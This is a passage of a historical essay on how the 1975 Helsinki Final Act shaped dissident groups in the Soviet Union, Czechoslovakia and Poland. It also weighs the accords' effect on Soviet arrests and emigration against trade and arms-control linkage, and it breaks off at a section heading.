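In August 1975, Soviet newspapers printed the whole Final Act, including the humanitarian articles. Until then, the authorities had published the country's human-rights obligations only in special editions with tiny print runs. Alexeyeva can explain the change only by supposing that the KGB's leaders believed the dissident movement was finished. She writes that readers were astonished, and that people whom officials had turned away began, on their own initiative, to cite Helsinki in their petitions.

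Most experienced activists thought the Final Act was a step backwards from the Universal Declaration and the UN covenants, which state the same rights more firmly. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, disagreed. He had lost his job in 1956 after first trying to address the government, and had moved to Armenia for fifteen years. After returning to Moscow, he was out of work again when he wrote to Brezhnev in 1973. He concluded that Soviet leaders would listen to their citizens only through an intermediary, and the UN had declined to act as one.

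Orlov saw that the other signatories of the Final Act could monitor Moscow's human-rights record. Like the Western diplomats who argued from the place of Principle VII in the security basket, he reasoned that a government's treatment of its critics now concerned other governments. International bodies had never checked whether Moscow was keeping the covenants, Alexeyeva writes, but the Final Act provided for a meeting at which other governments could ask about its compliance.

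In the spring of 1976 Orlov needed someone who could write, edit and type, and he asked Alexeyeva to meet him on the benches in front of the Bolshoi Theatre. Couples used the spot for trysts, so two people talking there had some privacy (Savranskaya, Blanton and Melyakova, *The Alexeyeva File*, 2012). On 12 May, at a press conference that Sakharov had called, Orlov announced the Group to Assist the Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR. According to the Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981), the members chose that name to stress their loyalty and their readiness to work with the authorities.

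Eleven people joined at the start. Vitaly Rubin and Anatoly Shcharansky belonged to the movement for Jewish emigration, whose members had never before joined an independent group of this kind. Marchenko signed from exile in Siberia. Malva Landa joined but disagreed with the declaration's invitation to citizens of every signatory state to form similar groups, because she thought it ignored how different a Soviet group's position would be.

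### How the Moscow group worked

*Moscow Helsinki Group* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1976) reproduces the declaration in which the founders described their method. They would monitor compliance only with Principle VII and the main parts of Basket III. Soviet citizens could bring them written complaints about violations. Members would condense each complaint, send it to the heads of all the signatory states and to the public, and keep the signed original. They would also collect information from other sources and say how reliable it was. Because they could not always investigate for themselves, they would ask foreign governments to send an international commission for the worst cases, such as officials removing children from religious parents or doctors confining dissenters in psychiatric hospitals.

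The group made thirty-five copies of each report and sent them by registered post to Brezhnev and the embassies of the other signatories. "Our letters were intercepted, they didn't reach the embassies," Alexeyeva said in an interview quoted by The Moscow Times (2020). The members turned instead to foreign journalists, who passed the reports to their newspapers and governments.

The group chose as its first case Mustafa Dzhemilev, a Crimean Tatar who had signed the Action Group's letter in 1969. It argued that his latest sentence violated Principle VII, on human rights, and Principle VIII, on self-determination. It also anticipated the obvious official answer. Principle VI, the group wrote, protects a state's laws and customs but not "lawlessness disguised by falsification", so a government could not invoke it to shield a rigged trial. Diplomats in Geneva had left this lawyerly reading open,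 and a group of private citizens put it forward within days of forming.

TASS, the Soviet news agency, replied on 15 May with a statement for foreign readers that accused Orlov of casting doubt on Soviet sincerity in carrying out the agreement. Sakharov and Turchin pointed out that TASS had got the group's name wrong and had attacked Orlov personally. They thought an open attack on a group with such aims would have been embarrassing. The KGB did not arrest any members until February 1977.

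Much of the Moscow Helsinki Group's early material came from organisations that already existed. Baptists had long run a council of prisoners' relatives with its own bulletin, and the group drew on it for a report about children taken from religious families. Other people came on their own, such as Ivan Kareysha, a farm worker from the Vitebsk region, who came because his collective farm had expelled him for complaining about local officials. In December 1976 Alexeyeva travelled to Lithuania, where a Vilnius school had expelled seven boys who refused to give false testimony against Viktoras Petkus, a member of the Lithuanian Helsinki group. The Lithuanian education minister had never heard of the Moscow group but assumed that anything from Moscow was important. He agreed to help the boys, then changed his mind when somebody told him who Alexeyeva was.

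The group had written 26 documents for the Belgrade meeting and 138 when the Madrid meeting opened in November 1980. The total had reached 195 by September 1982, when the only three members still free disbanded the group. The documents covered emigration, fair trials, prison conditions and freedom of information, as well as social and economic rights, which the Final Act covers only briefly.

People in other Soviet republics copied the Moscow group's model before anyone abroad did. Groups announced their formation in Ukraine on 9 November 1976, in Lithuania on 1 December, in Georgia on 14 January 1977 and in Armenia on 1 April. They were independent of the Moscow group, and most of their members came from local national movements.

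Alexeyeva's figures on protest letters are the best measure of what had changed. In the petition campaign of 1968, after an earlier round of trials, 70 per cent of the signatories lived in Moscow and most of them were liberal intellectuals. About as many people signed protests when the police arrested members of the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1977 and 1978, but only 27 per cent of them were Muscovites. Most of the others had long been active in human-rights, national or religious movements. The Final Act had apparently not increased the number of people willing to sign, though it had brought together people who had previously worked apart. These figures fit well with Thomas's description of the Act as a common platform, but less well with his wider claim that it mobilised opposition.

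Members of the group changed their assessment over time. On 1 August 1976, the first anniversary of the signing, they judged that the accords had helped and probably would go on helping. As evidence they cited the release of Leonid Plyushch, a mathematician and former Action Group member, and exit permits for some of the Jews whom the authorities had previously refused. They did not credit the accords alone, writing that the end of the Vietnam War and growing Soviet purchases of foreign grain had also made Moscow more open to pressure. By 1984 Alexeyeva, then in exile in the United States, had concluded that the attempt to ease repression through Western mediation had failed. She wrote that it had instead produced an alliance nobody had expected, between human-rights activists and the religious and national movements.

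### Charter 77 and the law register

Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77 in January 1977, and writers often treat it as another Helsinki group, but the occasion for it was local. In 1976 the authorities tried members of a rock band, the Plastic People of the Universe, for disturbing the peace, and sentenced them to between 8 and 18 months. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Declaration of Charter 77* describes the Charter as a petition for the band's freedom, but the signatories mention the "trial of young musicians" only once in the text, as an example of how the state punished free expression.

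Charter 77 bases its argument on a legal publication, and its opening sentence cites number 120 in the Czechoslovak Collection of Laws, dated 13 October 1976. Martin Šimečka, who grew up in a dissident family in Bratislava, mistakenly recalls in Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025) that the Helsinki accords appeared there. Number 120, Zbierka zákonov's *Vyhláška ministra zahraničných vecí z 10. mája 1976* (1976), is a foreign minister's decree on the two UN covenants. The Charter describes it correctly, as the English text in RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) shows, and adds that the covenants "were confirmed at Helsinki in 1975", which may be the source of the confusion.

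The mistake matters because the covenants, unlike the Final Act, were treaties. They were in force in Czechoslovakia from 23 March 1976, so citizens could claim that the state owed them these rights under its own law. The declaration cites eleven articles of the covenants, on subjects from strikes and schooling to the privacy of letters. It mentions Helsinki three times: once as confirming the covenants, once in a list of documents that support human rights, and once to note that the Belgrade meeting, due in the Charter's first year, would review the promises of 1975.

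The Charter's three spokesmen, the philosopher Jan Patočka, the playwright Václav Havel and the former politician Jiří Hájek, gave Helsinki a little more weight in the letter they sent to parliament with the declaration. In the English translation, Patočka, Havel and Hájek (1977) write that the Final Act solemnly confirmed the "relevance" of the covenants, but the Czech word, *závaznost*, means binding force. They were claiming that a document without legal force had reinforced two treaties that had it. The claim is legally doubtful but was politically useful, because their government had celebrated Helsinki far more loudly than it had the covenants.

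Helsinki may also have affected when dissidents could cite the covenants. Czechoslovakia signed them in October 1968, but its parliament did not consent to them until 11 November 1975, three months after the Helsinki summit. Three days before the vote, the prominent dissenters František Kriegel, Gertruda Sekaninová and František Vodsloň appealed to the government to carry out both the Final Act and the covenants, according to *Socialism and Human Rights*, a study of Charter 77 and the Prague Spring. All three signed the Charter a year later. The timing suggests that the summit sped up the vote, although other communist governments had ratified the covenants before the summit.

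The first signatories of Charter 77 came out of a conflict older than the Final Act. They included many historians, journalists and philosophers, and several people who listed themselves as "former political workers". The reform movement of 1968 and the purges that followed the invasion had left many educated people with grievances and with friends in the same position. In the declaration, the signatories complained that the authorities were still penalising people for views published legally years before.

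Šimečka credits two former communists, the writers Pavel Kohout and Ludvík Vaculík, with understanding the regime's weakness, which he calls a "morbid desire for western recognition". He did not sign the Charter because he wanted no dialogue with the authorities, and at the time he considered détente a betrayal. Contact with foreigners changed his mind. He met no Westerners in the 1970s, but after 1980 journalists and an Oxford professor began visiting his family. In the second half of the 1980s Karel Schwarzenberg, the chairman of the International Helsinki Federation, came to dinner. When Šimečka asked how an enemy of the state had crossed the border, Schwarzenberg replied that the authorities "had to let" him through.

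Šimečka probably overstates Helsinki's role when he says he believes none of these visitors could have come without it, since the first arrived five years after the signing, and Western students and scholars had been visiting parts of the bloc before 1975. His account is better evidence of what the contact meant to isolated people. The Charter's members also appealed to the Final Act more directly. According to the Helsinki Commission's *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia*, they called on the Czechoslovak delegation at the Madrid follow-up meeting to honour the whole agreement, including Principle VII.

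### Strikes in Poland

On 24 June 1976 the Polish government announced price rises, including 90 per cent for sugar and an average of 69 per cent for meat. The next day workers struck across the country, and in Radom protesters set fire to the party's provincial headquarters. According to Polish History, the police beat and tortured many of those they arrested, and employers dismissed others. Young people from a scout troop, a Catholic club and the student opposition brought the workers' families money and legal help. In September some of these young people joined older intellectuals to found the Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials, KOR.

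KOR's founders could explain their work without invoking Helsinki. In the *Oświadczenie Komitetu Obrony Robotników* (1977), a statement issued a year later, the committee recalled that its original aims were legal, financial and medical aid for the victims, the return of dismissed workers to their jobs, a full account of the repression, punishment for the torturers and a parliamentary inquiry. The committee said it would have no reason to exist once the authorities had met these demands.

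Alexeyeva nevertheless lists KOR among the groups that sprang up after the Moscow group, which she calls the seed of the international Helsinki movement. KOR did appear four months later, but its origins were Polish. Richardson-Little and colleagues trace them to 1968, when the government crushed student protests and left-wing Catholic intellectuals offered help to disillusioned reform communists. The two circles had distrusted each other, and they looked for common ground in the idea of human dignity. By the early 1970s they had developed a shared language of human rights and formed friendships, and KOR later grew out of both.

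Helsinki still had some influence on them. In 1975 the government introduced a labour code with no right to strike, signed the Final Act in August, and announced changes to the constitution in September. Przystanek Historia's *List 59*, an account of the protest letter that 59 intellectuals then sent to the authorities, says that Poles saw this sequence as open hypocrisy. The idea for the letter came from a circle that included Jacek Kuroń, later a leader of KOR, and met in the flat of Aniela Steinsbergowa, who became one of KOR's founders. Andrzej Celiński, an activist of the time, told the Bush Center that the Helsinki process was a "significant external circumstance" in KOR's beginnings. That seems about right. The Final Act made the government's conduct look worse and gave its critics a foreign audience, but they organised because of the strikes.

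A second Polish group, formed after KOR, did take Helsinki as its starting point. According to Polish History's *To the Polish people* (2020), the founders of the Movement for Defence of Human and Citizen's Rights, launched in March 1977, cited the accords and planned campaigns to make the authorities obey them. They were further to the right than KOR and soon called openly for Polish independence. KOR's founders were wary of them, and some accused them of trying to split the opposition or of working for the security service. The Final Act did not unite the two groups as it had helped unite dissidents in the Soviet Union.

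Poles may also have found the text harder to obtain. The Confederation of Independent Poland, an opposition party that grew partly out of that second group, complained to the CSCE states in e-Archiwum KPN's *Do uczestników KBWE* that Polish citizens could not obtain the covenants or the Helsinki commitments, and that the police confiscated copies of the covenants during searches. If so, the government was ignoring its promise to publicise the Final Act, and the opposition would have struggled to mobilise people around a document that few had read.

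### The same text in other countries

Romania, Bulgaria and East Germany signed the Final Act alongside their allies, but none of them saw organised monitoring on the Soviet or Czechoslovak scale in the 1970s. According to Richardson-Little and colleagues, dissidents first invoked human rights in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, then in Poland and Czechoslovakia in the 1970s, and in East Germany and Bulgaria only in the 1980s. Alexeyeva writes that people in Romania and East Germany made the same demands, but she names no lasting group in either country. Since all these governments signed the same text, the text alone cannot explain why citizens organised in some countries and not in others.

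Earlier ties among dissidents explain more than the Final Act does. In each of the three countries with an active movement, some dissidents had already worked or suffered together before August 1975: editors and petitioners in Moscow, defeated reformers in Prague, and Catholics and former communists in Warsaw. Differences in policing and in the chance to leave may matter as much. Discontented East Germans could cite Basket III when applying for exit visas to West Germany, which may have drawn away people who would otherwise have stayed and formed a group.

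Comparing republics within the Soviet Union avoids some of these difficulties, because they were all covered by the same signature, policed by the same KGB and given the same text of the Act in the newspapers. By the spring of 1977 Helsinki groups had appeared in four of the fourteen non-Russian republics, and their members came mainly from existing national movements. This again suggests that the Final Act had an effect where people had already begun to organise.

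The republics also provide the best evidence for Thomas's argument. Alexeyeva writes that the Helsinki groups in Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia were the first associations of any kind there to work openly for public causes. Activists had circulated forbidden texts and protested about trials for years, but nobody had published a list of members and invited the public to bring complaints until Orlov's group showed them how.

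## Whether the commitments restrained communist governments

Soviet authorities made an average of 87 known political arrests a year between 1975 and 1978 and 238 a year between 1980 and 1982, according to Peter Reddaway's *Soviet Policies on Dissent and Emigration* (1984). The Soviet government was a signatory to the Final Act in both periods, so its signature alone cannot explain the increase. Most of the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders restrained themselves while they hoped to gain something from good relations with the West, and stopped when they lost that hope.

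### What Andropov reported

On 29 December 1975, five months after the Helsinki summit, Andropov sent the party's Central Committee a top-secret report defending the arrest of dissidents (KGB, 1975). The French and Italian Communist parties had begun to criticise the arrests in public, and he wanted Moscow to hold firm. According to the report, 860 people were serving sentences for especially grave crimes against the state, 261 of them for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda, a charge that covered much written and spoken criticism.

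Andropov used his figures to argue that repression was mild and becoming milder. Courts sentenced 1,583 people under the two main articles against dissent from 1967 to 1975, compared with 3,448 in the previous nine years. But 1,416 of those 3,448 were sentenced in 1958 alone, so convictions began to fall well before détente.

The fall partly reflects the KGB's growing preference for what it called prophylactic work, which meant summoning people and warning them to stop before it resorted to prosecution. From 1971 to 1974 it warned 63,108 people and broke up 1,839 groups as they were forming. A KGB memorandum of October 1975, hosted by the Bukovsky Archive (2018), shows that many of these warnings were public humiliations. Officers confronted about 11,900 people at staff meetings or before courts of their workmates, and about 15,200 more in the presence of representatives of the public. Only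 50 of the people warned were later criminally punished. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who later advised Gorbachev, wrote in his diary (*Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev*) that the number of warnings struck him.

The number of prisoners is a poor measure of freedom because a government that can silence tens of thousands of people with a warning does not need many prisoners. Andropov's total also left out anyone jailed on an ordinary criminal charge. According to an unofficial report that Reddaway cites, Ukrainian KGB head Vitaly Fedorchuk told an audience that some Ukrainian nationalists had gone to prison on such charges "to avoid unnecessary international friction". In those cases Western attention changed the charge without helping the prisoner.

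Andropov's report does not mention the Final Act. He complained that foreigners were measuring Soviet laws against the Universal Declaration, and that dissidents were trying to work "from legal positions". The National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research institute that published the report in English, nonetheless places it among the consequences of Helsinki and the foreign pressure that followed. The pressure Andropov discusses came from fellow communists. He told the Central Committee that it could make no concessions of principle to them, because one would lead to more demands. But he also wrote that the KGB considered the interests of its friends in the West as far as possible when it took especially harsh action.

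### The years of fewer arrests

Reddaway based his figures on about 3,650 political arrests since 1953, most reported abroad by dissidents. He could not say whether these were a fifth of the real total or four-fifths. The trend is still informative because the KGB needed the party's permission to arrest a dissident, and its officers had instructions to try milder measures first. A rise or fall in arrests therefore probably reflects a decision by the leadership.

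Known arrests averaged 185 a year from 1968 to 1973 and began to fall in 1974, while diplomats in Geneva were still drafting the Final Act. Reddaway attributes much of the fall to Western insistence on human-rights clauses, because Soviet leaders did not want a scandal to spoil the conference. He also mentions the American National Academy of Sciences' threat to end scientific exchanges if the Soviet authorities arrested Sakharov, and the first strong protests by Western psychiatrists against the confinement of dissenters in mental hospitals.

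The half-yearly arrest figures are the best evidence that Helsinki itself had an effect. Reddaway's tables show about 55 arrests in the first half of 1975 and 26 in the second half, immediately after the summit, which was the lowest half-yearly total since early 1965. He thinks the review meeting due in Belgrade two years later made Soviet leaders still more cautious. Arrests rose to 93 in 1976 but remained at about half the earlier level.

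Religious believers benefited most from the lull in arrests around the time of the Final Act. Known arrests on religious grounds fell from 74 in 1973 to 10 in 1975, and Baptists accounted for most of that drop. Arrests for what Reddaway calls socio-political dissent fell by only about a quarter. That category includes most human-rights campaigners in Moscow, the people most likely to quote the Final Act.

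Reddaway's totals leave out detentions of ten to fifteen days. They are also slightly low for the 1970s because the authorities allowed or pushed perhaps a dozen or two people a year to emigrate instead of jailing them. Neither omission is large enough to explain a fall of more than half.

Soviet documents released in the 1990s support his explanation. The National Security Archive (2006), which published a selection of them, concludes that the KGB was at first cautious about suppressing the human-rights movement because it worried about détente and the Western communist parties. Reddaway reached much the same view without access to the archives, so the two accounts are largely independent.

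### The crackdown and the case of Yuri Orlov

This caution did not last long for the Helsinki groups. In November 1976 Andropov informed the Central Committee that Orlov was asking the American embassy to recognise the Moscow group officially and to use its reports at Belgrade. In the memorandum, which the Bukovsky Archive reproduces, he said that the KGB was taking steps to compromise the members and "put an end to their hostile activities". Around the same time an official told a closed meeting of newspaper editors that the leadership had decided to imprison the 50 most active dissidents, and that it was time to "show strength and not pay attention to the West".

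On 20 January 1977, the day Carter became president, the Central Committee's Secretariat passed a resolution to stop the activities of four people, including Orlov and Ginzburg. The police arrested both men the following month. Carter, several allied governments and much of the Western public protested. Reddaway believes that the Politburo soon retreated from the wider plan. There were only 82 known arrests in 1977, and most of the people arrested were obscure. The leaders of the Helsinki groups were the exception, because they aimed their reports at the governments whose goodwill Moscow wanted.

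Orlov was not tried until May 1978, two months after the Belgrade meeting closed. The court found that his letters about human-rights abuses were "slanderous fabrications" meant to weaken the state. It sentenced him to seven years in labour camps and five in exile, the maximum under Article 70 of the criminal code. The foreign attention Orlov had sought did not prevent his conviction or sentence, and at most delayed the trial.

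In November 1979 the Politburo turned to much harsher policies. Reddaway, who calls his account of the change informed speculation, starts with Brezhnev's failing health. Rivals in the leadership were building support by promising discipline, and a decree on law and order that summer gave them a programme. The authorities also wanted no protests at the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Détente had produced neither normal American tariffs nor cheap credit, and Congress was reluctant to approve the SALT II arms treaty. The invasion of Afghanistan that December destroyed most of what was left of détente. Western governments imposed embargoes and boycotts, and Soviet leaders then had little more to lose by jailing their critics.

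Police arrested leading members of every movement, then the people who replaced them. In January 1980 the authorities sent Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky without trial. Courts gave longer sentences, and prisoners who would not promise to stay out of politics often received a second term as the first was ending. Soviet engineers cut telephone circuits to the West by two-thirds. Moscow had stopped jamming foreign radio stations in 1973 as a gesture towards the Geneva talks, but now resumed it. A party official admitted to a dissident in 1980, "We signed the Helsinki accords, but morally we are against them."

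By 1985 the CIA had concluded that these measures had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity and nationalist dissent. The agency had reason to portray the Soviet government harshly, but the KGB made the same claim about itself. Semyon Tsvigun, one of its deputy chairmen, wrote in the party's main journal in 1981 that the KGB had exposed the so-called defenders of rights and rendered them harmless. Researchers differ on when repression was worst. The National Security Archive says that arrests peaked in 1983, while Reddaway's figures peak in 1980 to 1982, though he expected late reports to raise the totals for later years.

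Orlov served all seven years in the camps and was living in Siberian exile when Gorbachev's government sent him to the United States in the autumn of 1986 as part of the settlement of a spy scandal. An American briefing paper written during the negotiations described his declining health. He was received at the White House on 7 October, four days before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik to discuss nuclear weapons.

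In 1990 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled Orlov's conviction. It held that he had criticised officials for failing to comply with "specific points of international agreements on human rights", and that such criticism was not a crime. The Moscow Helsinki Group had made almost exactly this argument in 1976, but the judges accepted it only after political change had made it safe to do so.

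### What Western money and arms talks bought

Orlov's release is an example of what Selvage calls "transformation by linkage". In Pap's summary, the need for Western credits and arms agreements constrained the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even as they crushed dissent at home.

A related study by the German historian Oliver Bange, which Pap also summarises, traces the same pattern into the late 1980s. Bange argues that under Gorbachev the Soviet leadership traded human-rights concessions for progress in the talks on military confidence-building. Stasi officers regarded this as a "sell-out" because it weakened the government's control over society in exchange for military security. Their complaint is useful evidence because they had no reason to flatter the West.

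East Germany's decision in 1984 to let about 35,000 people emigrate, several times the usual number, is harder to interpret. Morgan attributes it partly to the leaders' feeling that they had to honour their signature. But the West German government also guaranteed bank loans to East Germany of a billion marks in 1983 and 950 million in 1984. East German leaders also hoped that letting the most discontented citizens go would calm the country. Instead, the departures encouraged many others to apply.

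The money probably explains the timing better than the Final Act does, because East Germany had signed the Act nine years earlier. The Act still shaped the concession. Thousands of East Germans had already cited Basket III in their applications to leave, which gave officials a list of people to release. The Act also gave West German negotiators an agreed subject, family reunification, on which to make requests.

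Linkage of this kind helped most when a powerful foreign government cared about the people concerned. Pentecostal Christians had campaigned to leave the Soviet Union since 1973, and officials turned almost all of them down. The Final Act promised Pentecostals and Jews the same treatment, but in 1980 a KGB colonel told one Pentecostal group not to compare themselves with the Jews. "They fetch a good price," he said. "But we get very little for you."

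### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, most of whom were Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Congressman Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that Congress passed as part of the Trade Act of 1974. It made free emigration a condition of certain trade benefits for countries with state-run economies (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a survey for Congress). The main benefits were government credits and "most favoured nation" status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that most trading partners pay. A president could waive the restriction for a year at a time if emigration improved.

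The amendment had the most influence before it became law. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, reports that Brezhnev held a closed Politburo session on 20 March 1973 in response to the proposal. The authorities soon stopped collecting the tax. The meeting supports trade as an explanation of Soviet behaviour over its rivals, since the Politburo was discussing exit visas because of a tariff bill.

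Congress then limited new American credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, through a separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. They repudiated the trade agreement in January 1975 and went to the Helsinki summit that summer without the lower tariffs or the loans that détente had seemed to promise.

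The table below shows Jewish emigration alongside the main events. The totals for 1970 to 1975 count visas for Israel and come from the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*. The rate for 1976 comes from Shindler's 1976 article *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate*. Most later figures come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Behind the Headlines*, *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*. The figures for 1980 and 1983 come from Reddaway.

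| Year | Jewish emigrants | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Leningrad trial of Jews accused of planning a hijacking |
| 1971 | 14,300 | Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing |
| 1972 | 31,300 | SALT I, trade agreement, exit tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Jackson–Vanik before Congress; tax collection stops; CSCE opens |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress caps credits and passes the trade bill |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement; Helsinki summit |
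| 1976 | about 14,000 | First Helsinki groups |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Carter takes office; Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | Belgrade meeting closes; SALT II talks |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II signed; invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1980 | 21,471 | Western embargoes; Madrid meeting opens |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 2,688 | Madrid meeting adjourns and resumes |
| 1983 | 1,315 | Madrid meeting closes; talks on missiles in Europe break down |
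| 1984 | 896 | No arms talks under way |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Arms talks resume; Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 914 | Reykjavik summit |
| 1987 | 8,155 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | 18,965 | Reagan visits Moscow |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Vienna meeting closes |

The sources agree well, although they count slightly different things. The yearly figures up to 1988 add up to about 291,000, the same total as in demographer Mark Tolts's *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (2019). The American Jewish Year Book (1977), which counted arrivals in Vienna, shows the same rise and fall in the early 1970s.

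Emigration from the Soviet Union followed relations between the superpowers much more closely than it followed Helsinki. The two highest totals before the summit came in the years of SALT I and the trade agreement. Emigration then fell as Congress turned against the agreement, and the Final Act did not reverse the decline. If the promises in Basket III had led to more emigration, the rate should have risen in 1976, but it was almost the same as in 1975. The highest total of the 1970s came in 1979, when the Soviet government wanted the American Senate to approve SALT II and still hoped for better trade terms.

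In *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Freedman (1982) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole decade. He thinks Soviet leaders let Jews emigrate because they wanted grain, technology and arms limits, and because they feared an American alliance with China. In the first nine months of 1971, for example, about 200 Jews left each month. Kissinger went to Beijing that July, and by December 3,000 were leaving each month. Freedman wrote when the Soviet archives were closed, and he acknowledges that other analysts put domestic politics first.

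Specialists have long disagreed about whether the amendment helped. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) judged it against Jackson's own prediction of 60,000 emigrants a year; the average from 1975 to 1986 was 12,814. Reddaway called the idea that it had failed a Western myth and thought it had greatly helped Jewish emigration from 1972 until 1979. He relied on work by William Korey of B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation, but Korey himself was more cautious. JTA's *Korey Emigration of Soviet Jews Is Part of the Atmosphere of Detente* reports an interview in which he said the amendment had had "only limited utility" because the limit on credits had largely neutralised it.

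Korey's explanation fits the dates best. The prospect of losing a trade agreement persuaded Moscow to drop the tax in 1973. Once the agreement was gone, and Congress had capped the credits anyway, Soviet leaders had less reason to comply. The 1979 peak shows that they would still respond when they thought a better offer might come, but they also wanted the arms treaty at the time, so it is unclear how much of that response was due to Jackson–Vanik.

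The Final Act may even have given Soviet officials a new excuse for refusing to let people emigrate, because Basket III promised only to help reunite families. In November 1979 Soviet visa offices began accepting applications only from people with an invitation from close relatives abroad. By 1983 an official committee was claiming that all the divided families had been reunited and that nobody else wanted to go. This claim kept to the wording of the promise but was false, since tens of thousands of Soviet Jews had asked for invitations from Israel.

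Soviet Germans are a partial exception to the pattern. Their emigration peaked at 9,704 in 1976, the year after the summit, and fell to 1,447 by 1983. West Germany was the government asking for their emigration, and it had better relations with Moscow in 1976 than the United States did. This again suggests that emigration depended on relations between particular governments, although Helsinki and détente coincided in this case and the figures cannot separate their effects.

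### What Belgrade and Madrid achieved

The two follow-up meetings gave Western governments a regular occasion to complain, but neither produced quick improvements. At Belgrade, the Soviet delegation could not stop the Americans from naming prisoners, but it kept criticism out of the closing document, which required consensus. That document, issued in March 1978, was short and did not mention human rights.

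The prospect of the Belgrade meeting discouraged repression at first but encouraged it as the meeting drew near. Reddaway credits it with keeping arrests low in 1975 and 1976. But the arrests of early 1977 came about eight months before the main meeting opened, roughly as far ahead as the purge before the Olympics. The Soviet leadership evidently wanted the most active monitors out of the way before foreigners arrived.

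The Madrid meeting opened in November 1980 and lasted almost three years, because Poland's declaration of martial law in December 1981 nearly ended it. Kampelman and other Western delegates repeatedly named prisoners, but Soviet courts continued to sentence more people. The closing document of September 1983 nonetheless contained useful additions. The signatories agreed to normally decide family-reunification requests within six months and to let workers form and join trade unions freely, subject to each state's laws. They also scheduled the expert meetings on human rights and human contacts, and the Stockholm conference on military security.

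At first, communist governments' conduct did not match the commitments they made at the Madrid meeting. Poland accepted the clause on trade unions eleven months after it had outlawed Solidarity. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell further in the year after the meeting, to 896. But in mid-1983, while the Madrid talks were still going on, seven Siberian Pentecostals who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978 received permission to emigrate. Reddaway thinks Moscow was trying to improve the atmosphere at the missile talks in Geneva. Kampelman credited his own private conversations in Madrid with Sergei Kondrashev, a KGB general on the Soviet delegation. Reagan had also raised the case personally with the Soviet ambassador, so several channels may have contributed.

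The Madrid meeting's larger achievement was reaching an agreement at all in 1983, when the Soviet government was negotiating successfully with the West on almost nothing else. Had either side walked out, Gorbachev's diplomats would have had no forum in which to trade concessions later. Keeping the talks alive took years to help any prisoner.

### Human-rights treaties elsewhere

Seven communist countries are too few to show whether such promises usually change conduct, but research on human-rights treaties covers governments around the world. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui examined government repression from 1976 to 1999. They used a five-point scale of abuses such as torture, killing and political imprisonment, and controlled for other influences such as wealth, democracy and war. Ratifying more treaties was not by itself associated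 with better treatment, and was sometimes associated with worse. Governments treated people better where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations.

They called this the "paradox of empty promises". Rulers sign treaties for show, but the publicity around human rights gives campaigners something to use against them. Snyder's account of the Final Act is very similar. A second study by the same pair, *Justice Lost!* (2007), is less encouraging. It focused on the most repressive governments and on two treaties, the covenant on civil and political rights and the convention against torture. Ratification mostly made no difference to these governments, even many years later, and neither democratic reforms nor an active civil society explained the exceptions well.

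Beth Simmons is more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She thinks treaties work through citizens, who use them to put issues on the political agenda, go to court and organise. Governments that ratify may be those that already intended to behave well. To account for this, she estimated the likelihood of ratification from factors such as what neighbouring states had done and the country's legal tradition, which should not directly affect how police treat prisoners.

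Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in a stable democracy have less need of a treaty, while those in a stable dictatorship have little chance of using one successfully. On that account, a human-rights promise should have achieved little in the Soviet Union of 1977. Conditions were better in Poland in 1980 or Hungary in the late 1980s, because citizens had some room to organise and officials were uncertain how far to go.

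The disagreement between these studies depends partly on how researchers measure abuse. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that organisations such as Amnesty International have become stricter over the decades. They look in more places and count more acts as violations, so a country's record can appear unchanged while its conduct improves. Fariss combined thirteen existing measures for 1949 to 2010 in a model that allows the standard to change. The corrected figures show an improvement over time. They also show that ratifying the convention against torture is associated with more respect for rights instead of less, though this does not prove that the convention caused the improvement.

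The same reasoning strengthens Reddaway's evidence. More people were collecting reports of Soviet arrests after 1976 than before. This should have raised the recorded total even if the KGB had changed nothing, but the total stayed low. After 1979 the KGB jailed many of the people collecting reports, yet the recorded total almost tripled. Soviet policy therefore probably eased more in the mid-1970s, and hardened more after détente collapsed, than the figures show.

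## The Final Act in the fall of communist rule, and what lasted

By the time Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the KGB had jailed, exiled or silenced nearly everyone who had quoted the Final Act against the government. Within four years he had freed hundreds of political prisoners, stopped the jamming of foreign radio stations, let far more people leave the country and allowed foreign officers to inspect Soviet military exercises. All four steps brought Soviet conduct closer to the commitments Brezhnev had signed in 1975. Gorbachev may have acted out of conviction, because the Soviet economy could not support the arms race, or because Western governments offered something in return, and the mix of reasons differed from step to step.

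### Prisoners, radio, travel and inspections

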